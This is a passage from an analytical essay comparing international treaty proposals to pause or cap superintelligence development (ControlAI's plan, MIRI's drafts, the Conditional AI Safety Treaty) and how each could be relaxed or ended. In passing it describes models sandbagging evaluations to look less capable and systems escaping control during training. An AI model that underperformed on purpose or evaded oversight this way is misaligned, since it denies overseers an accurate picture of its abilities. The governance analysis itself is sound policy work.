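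Stopping a run might be easier than approving one, because several parties might be able to do it. Under the safety phase, national regulators could shut down training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies. GUARD's host country would therefore have a regulator with these powers, though a treaty might exempt an international laboratory from them. The chips could stop running once a licence expired. Other countries could threaten sanctions, but these would probably take effect too slowly to interrupt a run already under way.

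A completed system would have to pass another test before anyone outside GUARD could use it. Only research that was "proven safe" and safe by design could leave GUARD, and some of it might go only to member governments. But this test would come after the system was built, and Miotti argues for bounded AI on the grounds that developers should know what a system can do before they build it. A system that escaped during training would never undergo the test.

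The release decision also affects what members would get for joining. The interviewer asked how Nigeria, for example, could be sure of receiving GUARD's discoveries, given that many would have both helpful and harmful uses. Miotti accepted that misuse would remain a problem even if researchers learned to control AI. An advanced successor to AlphaFold could help someone create a new pathogen. A cautious judge might therefore withhold the most valuable results from the countries the promise of benefits was meant to attract.

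### What a science of intelligence would have to measure

The flourishing phase comes closest to supplying evidence for an exit. ControlAI wants researchers to develop a "robust science and metrology [measurement] of intelligence". Miotti says that developers cannot measure whether a model is at the level of a mouse, a cat or a person, and cannot use scaling laws to predict the point at which a model will write code or persuade people as well as a human does. He compares this to the early study of heat, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot water and noted the difference.

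To guide a decision about the limits, the new science would have to provide several things that Miotti describes in the interview:

- a scale on which researchers can compare AI systems with people
- a prediction, made before training, of where a planned system will fall on that scale
- a reliable account of what the system will be unable to do and how it might fail
- the point at which a system becomes capable enough to overpower people

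Regulators could then set a limit somewhat below that point, as engineers rate a bridge for less than the weight that would collapse it. Miotti calls this a simple solution to the problem of superintelligence. The evidence would justify raising the limits, perhaps considerably, up to a line that would still be forbidden to cross. It would not by itself show that crossing the line was safe. Miotti believes that developers could learn to bound general-purpose systems, but that the limits of a full superintelligence would be very hard to predict.

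Miotti would begin with better tests. Many of the benchmarks in use in 2024 were lists of multiple-choice questions, and developers sometimes trained their models on the questions themselves. People could use the scores to see which model was ahead, but not what that meant for the world. Miotti would have AI systems and human remote workers do exactly the same tasks, so that policymakers could learn, for example, whether a model can do 80 or 90 per cent of a salesperson's job. Economists and government AI safety institutes could start on this without waiting for a theory.

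Miotti looks to formal methods for guarantees about what a system will not do. Engineers using these methods write an exact specification and prove mathematically that a program meets it, as they already do for some military helicopter and nuclear software. Miotti concedes that the proofs are costly and suggests starting with a system's core components, under stated assumptions such as a fixed amount of computation and no internet access.

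The tests and the proofs have different weaknesses. Comparing an AI with remote workers can show that it has reached human level, where Miotti thinks the danger begins, but is less informative about how far beyond that level it has gone. The comparison also measures competence, while a regulator considering a higher limit needs to know whether the system will do what people want. A model might even perform badly on purpose to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. A proof would be less vulnerable to deception, but it covers only what its authors managed to specify, and its assumptions may fail once the system is in use.

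The interviewer doubted that the theory could come first, because engineers built steam engines before physicists understood them and made them safer by learning from failures. Miotti replied that humanity can survive an exploding factory and learn from it, but might get no second attempt with a superintelligence. He also pointed to the physicists who worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. They could calculate the risk because they had a theory of nuclear reactions, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

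His reply is a good reason not to build the most dangerous systems without a theory, but it doesn't show that researchers can develop the theory by studying weaker systems. If they can't, the flourishing phase might never produce enough evidence to move the limits very far. Researchers also still have much to learn. In June 2026 Miotti quoted an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that people understand perhaps three per cent of what happens inside AI models.

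### Criticism and ControlAI's replies

Much of the early criticism concerned the prohibition on AIs improving AIs. In an online discussion after the plan's release, one commenter argued that the rule addressed few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems limited the rule to a very small part of AI activity and excluded most ordinary software. The commenter answered that the definition seemed to cover nearly every useful AI system at the time, including ChatGPT.

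Both descriptions can be true, because most software is not a found system but most of the AI that companies want to use for research is. The rule might affect few programs and still be very expensive for the companies that must obey it. When the Future of Life Institute raised the case of an OpenAI researcher using a language model to write code, Miotti acknowledged that this lay on a spectrum and said courts and further discussion would settle the borderline cases. By June 2026 Miotti was accusing the leading companies of "cutting humans out of the process of AI development". The prohibition would now have to reverse an established practice, which is usually harder than preventing a new one.

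Another commenter considered algorithmic progress the plan's main weakness, since regulators cannot easily block it by watching large data centres. Miotti has answered similar questions by saying that compute limits are only one layer of defence. The comparison with remote workers is meant to catch a model that becomes too capable without crossing the compute threshold. That works only if someone tests the model, and a regulator might not notice a small project with efficient algorithms.

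One comment suggested that GUARD could raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions, which might make the plan more acceptable to the industry. This would also give the laboratory a financial reason to judge its own systems safe. Another comment was about emergency shutdowns of a model, which the plan assigns to the developer or its cloud-computing provider. The commenter feared that a company facing a large loss would hesitate, and proposed having the regulator shut models down instead, with companies allowed to sue if it did so needlessly. The commenter later concluded that the plan probably treats shutdowns by companies as a stopgap until controls built into the hardware are widely available.

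In June 2025 ControlAI and Apart Research, a group that runs AI safety hackathons, invited participants to red-team the plan, or look for weaknesses in it. Gideon Daniel Giftson T examined all six of its policies in an entry preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. The entry criticised vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, unfairness in the licensing system and a lack of preparation for rare, extreme events, and found that states had too little incentive to sign the treaty. The event's reviewer called the analysis thoughtful and singled out its points about sandbagging and the weak incentives to join.

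Giftson recommended a moratorium on general AI systems until the tools for analysing them catch up. This would ban more than ControlAI's plan does and replace the 20-year horizon with a scientific condition. The condition is reasonable but hard to apply, because the tools can catch up with one generation of models and fall behind the next. Someone would have to decide which models the condition covers and how fully the tools must be able to analyse them. Giftson also warned that, even with all the recommended changes, the plan could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

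Another participant asked how the plan would work in China. The safety phase relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making", and the participant doubted that a one-party state would allow such independence. Local officials might also protect a successful AI company. In the 2010s, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported industrial pollution and disabled monitoring equipment, and this changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

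The problem affects the exit as well as enforcement. If national regulators hid violations, an international commission that relied on them might conclude that the ban was secure and recommend moving on to more powerful systems. The critic saw a partial solution in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects alongside national agencies that are competent but not politically independent. ControlAI's commission could work similarly if its inspectors could visit data centres themselves.

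The critic's other main objection was to the order of the phases. The plan deals with defection by states in the stability phase, after the treaty system is in place, but a country's reasons for complying can change before then. In 2025 China depended on foreign suppliers for its most advanced chips, which gave it a reason to keep its access to them. Once it could make its own, it would lose less by leaving the treaty. The critic therefore wanted incentives from the beginning, including prominent roles in GUARD and an early commitment to share the profits of safe AGI. Miotti had already said in the interview that the treaty needs a "carrot" as well as sanctions, but he placed GUARD, the main carrot, in the stability phase. Tolga Bilge and Dave Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave the critic feedback on the work.

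### ControlAI's later position

In March 2025 ControlAI launched its Direct Institutional Plan. According to Longterm Wiki, the plan promotes safe-by-design engineering, the measurement of intelligence and human-controlled transformative AI. These are the aims of the flourishing phase, so ControlAI was still pursuing the same goals at that point.

Miotti's June 2026 essay concentrates on establishing a ban. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and make it national policy to prevent it elsewhere. The United States would then form an agreement with other countries, and the members would check one another's compliance. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. The essay doesn't mention GUARD or the three phases. It gives no date or condition for lifting the prohibition and names no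 body that could lift it.

Miotti may have left these out because he was writing a short article for a general audience, but parts of his argument suggest a permanent ban. He argues that a technology strong enough to defeat any government's security forces would be against the interest of every country, including the one that built it. By contrast, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, his 2023 draft with Wasil, allowed the compute threshold to be lifted if an international agency found compelling evidence of safety.

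Other passages leave more room for an exit. Miotti bases the case for urgency on the claim that no technical solution is "in sight", which implies that a solution would at least change the discussion. But he then argues that a solution would not be enough, because even if a brilliant scientist found one tomorrow, another company or country could still rush ahead with a dangerous system unless governments intervened. Any exit consistent with this argument would require findings that someone knows how to control superintelligence and that governments can stop everyone who doesn't use the method. The second finding could be harder to make, because it requires confidence in the conduct of every capable developer in the world.

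The essay also casts doubt on whether a ban could last 20 years. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible, possibly within a few years. He cites this as a reason to act quickly. An early agreement restricting chips and research might slow the trend. If it did not, small groups could eventually build superintelligence without inspectors noticing, and the ban would stop working while still formally in force.

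## Treaty councils that can amend or relax the ban: MIRI's two drafts

MIRI's two draft treaties contain written voting rules, which the MAGIC plan and *A Narrow Path* lack. Article I bans ASI in almost identical terms in both drafts and sets no condition for lifting the ban. The preamble comes closest to setting one when it affirms the need to prevent the creation of ASI "under present conditions". A preamble can guide a treaty's interpretation, but this one doesn't give anyone the power to declare that conditions have changed. Parties that wanted to permit ASI would have to amend Article I, and the two drafts differ greatly in who makes that decision.

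### An agency for all members and a council of two

The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It* in September 2025 would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs:

- The Conference of the Parties includes every member state, with one vote each. It meets at least once a year, sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects most of the council.
- The Executive Council has 15 members. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the conference fills the other ten for two-year terms.
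- The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, monitors compliance and proposes changes to the technical rules.

The five permanent members have no veto on this council, which takes most of its decisions by simple majority, so the United States and China could both be outvoted.

In the November 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues replaced the agency with a coalition. Its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body does much of the Secretariat's work, but either council member can veto its decisions. The council may invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but those states don't get a vote, and no organ gives all the parties one.

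In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) still proposed an international body to monitor AI development and enforce the bans. The November draft relies more on the American and Chinese governments, which would each run their own verification effort.

| Change | Who must agree in the September draft | Who must agree in the November draft |
|---|---|---|
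| Raise the compute limit for everyone | A majority of council members voting | The United States and China |
| Exempt one activity | The Director-General and two thirds of the council | The Director-General, with no American or Chinese veto |
| Amend the ban on ASI | Every party, though silence can count as consent | The United States and China |
| Change the limit for 30 days in an emergency | The Director-General | The Director-General, subject to veto |
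| Leave the treaty | The departing state | The departing state |

### Raising the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

If governments raised the limit on training runs tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, many existing models would still exceed it. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models above that level by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

Under the September draft, the change would go through three steps:

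1. The Director-General proposes the new limit. Any state can propose an amendment to the treaty, but proposals for technical changes come from the Director-General.
2. The Executive Council tries to reach consensus for up to 24 hours.
3. If it fails, the council votes. The change passes if a majority of the members present and voting support it.

The council needs two thirds of its members, or ten, for a quorum. If exactly ten attend and all of them vote, six can raise the limit. Abstentions lower that number. If four of the ten abstained, a vote of four to two would be enough. If every member attended and voted, raising the limit would take eight votes. The ten elected members are enough for a quorum by themselves, so they could raise the limit with no permanent member present.

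Opponents could respond by boycotting the meeting. If six members stayed away, the remaining nine would be too few for the council to act. The United States, China and four allies could therefore block an increase even if the other nine members all supported it. But a boycott would have a serious drawback, because it would also prevent the council from approving inspections of suspected secret sites.

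A state that lost the vote might argue that a tenfold increase is a fundamental revision of the treaty's rules on training, which would require an amendment. Under Article XI, the state could take this dispute to the Executive Council, which would then judge whether its own approval of the increase was within its powers.

Under the November draft's simpler rule, the technical body proposes the new limit, and either the United States or China can block it. If both want the increase, it applies to every party, even if all the others object.

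It is less clear whether both governments would have to approve the increase or just not block it. Article XIV makes the technical body's changes subject to the council's veto, which suggests that the increase would take effect unless a government objected. But Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that relaxing the thresholds requires consensus. Both governments would probably notice a tenfold increase, but a series of small ones might get through if they didn't need explicit approval.

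### From a higher limit to an actual training run

Even with a higher limit, developers would need approval for large training runs. In the November draft, anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report the code and data beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must also be at the site, and both must approve the run in writing.

This gives each government a second veto, over individual runs. After agreeing to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, China could tell its inspectors to reject every run above 10^24, including those in the United States or a third country, so the relaxation would have no practical effect. A government might accept a higher limit more readily if it could still block any particular project, but developers would be reluctant to invest in a large run that either of two rival governments might refuse.

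The September draft has a weaker check, since a run in the reporting band is approved if the agency doesn't respond in time. Its reporting rule also covers only runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the upper figure is fixed rather than tied to the current limit. If the council raised the limit to 10^25 and changed nothing else, the largest legal runs, those above 10^24, would fall outside the reporting rule. The council could avoid this by changing both figures together, and the November draft avoids it by applying the rule to every run above the lower threshold.

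Under either draft, the rules on research and chips would remain, as would a limit of 10^23 FLOP on each later round of training on an existing model. Unless the council raised that limit too, a developer that had used 10^25 FLOP to train a new model could use only one per cent as much on each later run to refine it. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, 16 H100 chips, would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations, so only the owners of declared data centres would benefit from the increase.

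If the higher limit turned out to be a mistake, the September draft would make it fairly easy to restore the old one, because another majority vote would suffice. The November draft requires consensus, so either government could block an increase from 10^24 FLOP to 10^25, but once the two had raised the limit, either could also block a return to 10^24. The other would then have to rely on its inspectors and refuse approval run by run.

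### An emergency power that works in both directions

Both drafts let the Director-General change three things immediately if inaction poses a security risk: the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. A change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The most obvious use of this power is to tighten the rules. If someone discovered a much more efficient training method, 10^24 FLOP might be enough to train a dangerous system, and the Director-General could lower the limit without waiting for a meeting. But both texts refer to "changes" rather than reductions, so they also permit an increase. A Director-General might argue for an increase because governments urgently needed a larger model to find weaknesses in critical software before attackers did, or because a covert project was close to success and its rivals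 had to catch up.

A temporary increase can have permanent results even if it lasts only thirty days. In that time, about 3,900 H100 chips at full speed can perform 10^25 operations, as can about 7,800 at half speed. Scher and colleagues classify a data centre as large if it has more than 10,000 such chips, so one large site could finish a run of that size before the emergency rule lapsed. The articles on training don't require anyone to delete the resulting model.

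The November draft offers better protection against the emergency power being used to raise a limit and allow a larger training run. Either council member could veto the higher limit, and either country's inspectors could refuse to let the run begin. Under the September draft, the Director-General heads the secretariat of the agency that reviews training runs, so one official could strongly influence both the decision to raise the limit and the approval of a project that relied on it. The council could dismiss that official, but only by a two-thirds vote. Both drafts could close this gap by allowing the emergency power only to tighten limits.

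### Carve-outs and the judgements left to officials

Article IV of each draft allows exemptions, including for safety evaluations, if the Director-General deems the activity safe. Neither draft caps the size of an exempted training run or sets a test for what counts as "safe".

The September draft also requires a two-thirds vote of the council, so exempting a single cancer-research project takes more votes than raising the limit for everyone. If all 15 members voted, the exemption would need ten votes and the general increase eight. Supporters with only eight or nine votes for the project would have a reason to propose the broader and riskier change instead. The November draft avoids this because the same two governments can veto either an exemption or a general increase.

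Carve-outs could matter a great deal for alignment research, which has to succeed before anyone can safely lift the ban. In an online discussion of the November paper, one commenter accepted that a halt might have to last for decades but objected to banning so much AI research. The commenter argued that time alone is not enough for alignment researchers, who also benefit from money, talent, computing power, and smarter AI systems to use as assistants and experimental subjects.

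Another participant replied that the governing body could handle much of this. If a government's safety team needed a lot of computing power for an experiment, it could apply to the body, which would ask a panel of independent researchers to check the claim. If the panel agreed, the body could commission a data centre for the team. The participant also thought that, by the time any treaty took effect, developers would probably have reached the limit of what was safe, so more capable systems would offer little benefit in the near term.

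Neither draft contains the sensible procedure that the reply describes. Neither gives researchers a right to apply for an exemption, sets up an independent panel or requires reasons for a refusal. Under the November draft, China could veto an exemption for an American safety team for fear that the team would learn how to build stronger systems, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese team. The disagreement between the two commenters therefore depends partly on how much rival governments would trust each other's safety research.

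Officials can also loosen both drafts' restrictions on research into better training methods by redefining which research they cover. One commenter described this as a committee deciding what counts as AGI research, and warned that the committee would face strong pressure to be lenient. The commenter suggested tests that would give it less discretion. For example, the ban might cover a system if other researchers could copy it into an unrelated field and it still worked well. A member of the drafting team replied that they did not have good answers about the details of the treaty article on research.

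### Amending the ban itself

The September draft makes Article I very hard to amend. Any party may propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support considering it, the same threshold that *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets for calling a conference to discuss an amendment. Every party must then accept the change. In a treaty with 100 members, a proposal to repeal Article I would need the support of 34 to be considered, and any one member could then block it.

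An amendment can also pass without 100 separate acceptances. If the Executive Council recommends it, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a government that ignores the notice has in effect consented. The recommendation needs only a council majority, which at a bare quorum is six votes. Those six votes could lift the ban on ASI if no party rejected the amendment in time, provided that a third of the parties had first agreed to consider the proposal. At least one government would very likely object to a repeal of Article I, but a technical-looking amendment that weakened it might attract less attention.

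Environmental treaties commonly give every party a veto, but here a veto would let a small state with no AI industry keep the ban in force after nearly everyone else was convinced that ASI was safe, or demand payment for its consent. The other members would be tempted to raise the compute limit by majority vote instead. The September draft thus makes the text of Article I much harder to change than the limit that gives it practical effect.

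Under the November draft, the council decides whether to amend Article I. It circulates the proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation, and the change takes effect once the council reaches consensus. There is no minimum time for comments. Other states may recommend amendments, but the council doesn't have to adopt them. The United States and China could therefore repeal the ban for everyone, but only if both agreed.

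States have never amended the 1967 Outer Space Treaty and have instead negotiated new treaties to deal with new problems. Scher and colleagues suggest repairing weaknesses in an AI agreement the same way, but states could also use a new treaty to replace the ban with a licensing system.

### Three-yearly reviews and the right to leave

Both drafts schedule a review conference every three years to check that the parties are realising the purposes of the preamble and carrying out the treaty's provisions. The conference would mainly consider whether the ban was working, though a government could cite the preamble's phrase "present conditions" to ask whether it was still needed.

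Neither review can lift restrictions directly. But in the September draft, the states that attend the review also elect ten of the council's 15 members, with half of those seats up for election each year. States that wanted a higher limit could win control of the council within two years and then raise the limit by majority vote. In the November draft, the council convenes the conference and invites the other parties, who can argue their case but don't elect council members. If the United States and China disagree, they can use a review to negotiate, but it provides no way to break the deadlock.

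Because the treaties have unlimited duration, the ban continues if a review is inconclusive. A state can withdraw on 12 months' notice, and it decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify withdrawal. Before leaving, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it, up to military strikes on AI facilities, if they have credible evidence that it is working towards ASI.

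These rules might deter a small country, but they would be harder to enforce against the United States or China. Under the November draft, if either one left, it would have to move its chips to a form of control that the Executive Council approves. The council acts by consensus, and the departing power would presumably keep its seat during the notice period, so it could block the arrangements for its own disarmament. After it left, even medium-sized training would stop unless the remaining parties amended the rule that both American and Chinese inspectors must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins.

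### Exit conditions outside the articles

The November paper does discuss when the ban should end. Scher and colleagues write that the details are open to debate but that the conditions might include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved problems for years
- an established consensus that methods for aligning ASI work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
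- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution

World leaders might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power and geopolitical instability. Scher and colleagues expect these problems to take years to address even if researchers solve alignment quickly.

Scher and colleagues don't specify how many years of success would satisfy the first condition, or on which problems. They argue elsewhere in the paper that much tougher alignment problems are likely to appear only in advanced systems, at capability levels where people could not recover from a failure. If so, ten years of success with systems below 10^24 FLOP would be limited evidence about ASI. The second condition would presumably have to make up for the missing evidence, and it raises the question of whose consensus counts.

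To meet the fourth condition for lifting the ban, the two governments would have to relax some of its rules first. A project that tried to build ASI would violate Article I, and one that trained models above the limit would need a carve-out or a higher limit. A cautious project could start with systems far short of ASI and seek permission at each step, but the articles do not provide for one.

An appendix to the paper places the end of the ban in a six-stage sequence. The agreement takes effect in Stage Four. In Stage Five, "Solving for ASI", the world works on alignment, misuse, economic disruption and concentration of power. In Stage Six it puts the solutions into practice and builds superintelligence safely. The appendix names no body that would declare Stage Five complete. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, so the appendix need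 not include a full procedure. But no article of the agreement turns the stages or the conditions into a test, or assigns anyone to certify the result.

In practice, the American and Chinese governments could end the ban without meeting any of the four conditions, and either could refuse to end it even if all four were met. An earlier research agenda by Barnett and Scher, who both worked on the November draft, made "justified confidence" the standard for ending a halt. The draft's articles don't require the council to show such confidence before it acts. An additional clause could at least require the technical body to publish a finding on each condition before any vote on Article I.

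The lack of a fixed date is deliberate, because Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades, given how little researchers understand about large neural networks. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but doubt that it would be enough. They also point out that leaders could still choose to shorten a halt planned to be long. That is true under their own amendment rule, which requires only two governments to agree, but much less so under the September draft, where any party could insist on continuing.

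### What the technical reviews can show

Article XIII provides the most regular source of evidence in either draft. It lets the technical body test models trained within the limits, and the results inform decisions on whether to revise the compute thresholds, the chip rules and the definitions of restricted research. The tests would show if models trained with 10^24 FLOP were becoming more capable each year despite the research ban. They could also show that a new way of prompting an old model made it much more capable.

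This helps more with tightening than with loosening. Tests on permitted models can show that the current limit has become too high, but they can't show directly that a limit ten times higher would be safe, because developers would not be allowed to train new general-purpose models of that size. The technical body might learn something from older models. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and Article XIII would cover any of these that received further training under the treaty. But a new model trained with the same amount of computation and better algorithms could be considerably more capable.

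The tests also mostly concern what a model can do, while the November paper's conditions require evidence that people can align and control much stronger systems. Testers may notice unexpected behaviour, but a long run of harmless results from weak models would not show that the methods used on them would work on ASI.

Access to the results is also unequal. Under both drafts, ordinary parties may receive a summary, and the Director-General can release more if that might reduce the risk of human extinction. Under the November draft, the technical body must also pass everything it receives or generates to the United States and China. Other states would find it hard to check the reasoning of these two governments, which decide whether to relax the ban.

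### Why only two governments?

Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that it reflects where power lies, since no agreement on AI could work without the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. They also argue that the agreement will be more responsive and flexible if fewer parties have to approve changes. In their commentary on the amendment rule, they add that requiring consensus makes the treaty harder to weaken under short-term pressure.

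The September draft shows why the great powers might insist on a veto. Under its rules, the United States could vote against a higher limit and lose, and other countries could then train models that it considered dangerous. A government that foresaw this might never join. Giving both powers a veto removes that fear but leaves every other government without one.

Governments outside the council could reasonably object to this arrangement. They would give up advanced AI development, open their data centres to inspection and accept the risk that the council might lift the ban too early. If 100 states joined, 98 would have no vote on that decision. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* explains that requiring a larger majority makes decisions harder to reach but means fewer states can be outvoted. Consensus is normally the most protective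 rule, but in the November draft it protects only the council's members.

One answer is that an uncontrollable ASI would threaten Americans and Chinese along with everyone else, so neither government has an interest in lifting the ban carelessly. This gives other states some protection against a blunder, but much less against a deal between the two powers. The United States and China could use their power of amendment to authorise a joint ASI project while keeping the ban in force for others. States that objected could leave, but only by giving up their chips.

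Scher and colleagues say revisions to the main text require "substantial support from the parties", but their amendment article requires the support of two parties. The phrase fits the September draft better. Scher and colleagues could keep the small council for urgent technical changes and require wider consent for amendments to Article I. This would slow the decision that is hardest to reverse and leave the rest of the treaty as flexible as they want.

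They also expect the council might grow to include other states with significant power or influence over AI development. Under consensus, each new member would gain a veto, so a larger council would find it harder both to relax the ban and to restore a limit it had raised. The existing members would presumably have to agree to each admission, and each one would dilute their control.

Later versions have not changed the design. The conference paper of July 2026 repeats the exit conditions and the reasons for a small council, and refers readers to the full report for the articles. MIRI's summary of May 2026 keeps the same rules on amendments, vetoes and reviews, but describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China, which makes expansion sound less likely. The summary's account of what follows adoption ends with research into the safe design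 of superhuman minds and leaves out the final stage, in which the world would build them.

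## Approving one system at a time against a risk limit: the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and similar plans

Under MIRI's drafts, officials can permit a particular project as an exception. In some other plans, such permission is the normal way forward. A developer who shows that a system is safe enough may build it, while the restriction still applies to every system that has not passed. The exit therefore depends on who grants each permission and what evidence they require.

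The main example is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in a 2024 essay in Time. Scholefield and colleagues listed the treaty's recommended provisions in their 2025 review.

### What triggers a pause

Under the 2024 version, signatories would halt "any potentially unsafe training within their borders" once AI came too close to escaping human control. The idea builds on "if-then commitments", promises that take effect only if testers find specified dangerous capabilities. Until then development could continue, and according to the Time essay, all AI at the time was far below the danger level. Developers could also keep building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control of a model was below, "say, 0.002% per year".

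The 2025 version replaces the general halt with a pause for each dangerous model:

1. Government AI safety institutes set a compute threshold and decide how to calculate it.
2. Developers above the threshold submit their models to audits during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Some of the auditors must come from public bodies and be able to examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers.
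3. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are below set levels.
4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states make sure its development pauses.

Under this version, an institute could also stop a model because it might malfunction in ways other than loss of control or help people do harm. But the provisions do not define "unacceptable" with a number, so the 0.002 per cent limit remains a suggestion from the earlier essay.

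Scholefield and colleagues also leave unclear what happens if testing is inconclusive. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states must impose a pause only if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. Suppose that after three months of testing, an institute has found nothing alarming but doesn't understand the model well enough to vouch for it. The developer has not met the first standard, but the institute has not made the finding that would require a pause.

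This could be the usual result, because small changes to the wording of a test can change a model's score considerably, and testers cannot anticipate every dangerous capability. A treaty would have to specify who bears the burden of proof, and the researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues disagree about this. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that it is safe.

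One online critic of the 2024 essay asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Another objected that the plan was presented as a solution but left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later. The 2025 provisions do little about the second objection. They partly address the first by requiring audits during development, though a model could still become dangerous between two audits.

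### Who controls the institutes

The Time article supports using the institutes because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the mostly private developers, but they still depend on governments. Scholefield and colleagues propose no joint appointments, fixed terms or protection from dismissal, so each government would presumably keep choosing who runs its own institute. A government that wanted its companies to lead the world could appoint someone lenient.

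Other countries would find a lenient judgement hard to correct. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. If an American company built a model, the American institute would test it and the British and Japanese institutes would rely on its findings. Shared methods would make those findings easier to accept, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several national institutes already use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing software. But the treaty has no vote or review panel to resolve the disagreement if the British institute still doubted the American result.

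It is also unclear who would represent China, whose participation Scholefield and colleagues consider essential. The Time essay lists China among the countries with a safety institute, but the 2025 review found no official national institute there, only five institutions that together perform similar functions.

The institutes' findings may not be final either. The 2025 paper's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions make states ultimately responsible for imposing the pause. A government that disliked a finding could therefore delay, and other states would have no body to complain to. A developer would have no right of appeal under the treaty, though national courts might hear a case.

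Scholefield and colleagues don't explain how a pause ends. Presumably the developer would change the model and submit it again, but they don't say whether the institute that imposed the pause must lift it, or whether a second institute could. The institutes could also end a pause by raising the compute threshold, which they can revise. For example, if they paused a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the threshold was 10^25, and later raised the threshold to 10^26, the model would no longer need their approval. The provisions don't require member states to vote on such a change, so the institutes could relax the whole system on their own.

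A scheme posted on an online forum has a firmer rule, under which a training run could exceed the limit if a supermajority of a neutral expert board found the case for its safety convincing. The limit would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ended. The board could vote to lower it after a discovery that made training more efficient. If the board did nothing, the limit would keep rising, whereas the threshold under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would stay the same.

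### What has become of the British and American institutes

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is an established testing body but not a regulator. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. It has no legal power to make companies hand over models.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It withdrew the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute regained access after 17 days.

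The interruption was short, but it exposed a problem for the treaty. If a pause requires institutes to find that a model's risk is unacceptable, the country where the developer is based could prevent the pause by denying them the access they need to examine the model. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. If it had to convince the institutes before proceeding, withholding access would stop the project.

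In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain lacks, among other things, defined risk thresholds, a legal right of access to models and a power to halt deployment. The British institute would need all three to do the job the treaty gives it. The committee also wrote that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. On the committee's view, the institute could estimate a model's risk but ministers would decide whether that risk was acceptable, whereas the treaty gives both judgements to the institutes.

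In October the British government sought stronger powers by proposing a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Enforcing such a law against an American company would be difficult without American cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on testing models before release and do more to support private assurance firms, whereas the treaty would require it to do more of the testing.

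In the United States, the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later reported that the administration had not published the framework. Some American bills would require approval before release, but none has become law, so neither country has an institute that can impose the kind of pause the treaty describes.

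### A limit of 0.002 per cent a year

A numerical limit would at least give the institutes a definite standard to apply. A risk of 0.002 per cent a year means an average of one loss of control per 50,000 years of operation for systems of this kind. The Time essay calls this limit "the safety threshold we accept for nuclear reactors" but gives no source.

The treaty's other documents use a different nuclear figure. *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (Otto, 2025), a summary of the 2025 paper, cites a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goal that a reactor should suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. That is 0.01 per cent a year, five times the limit in the essay.

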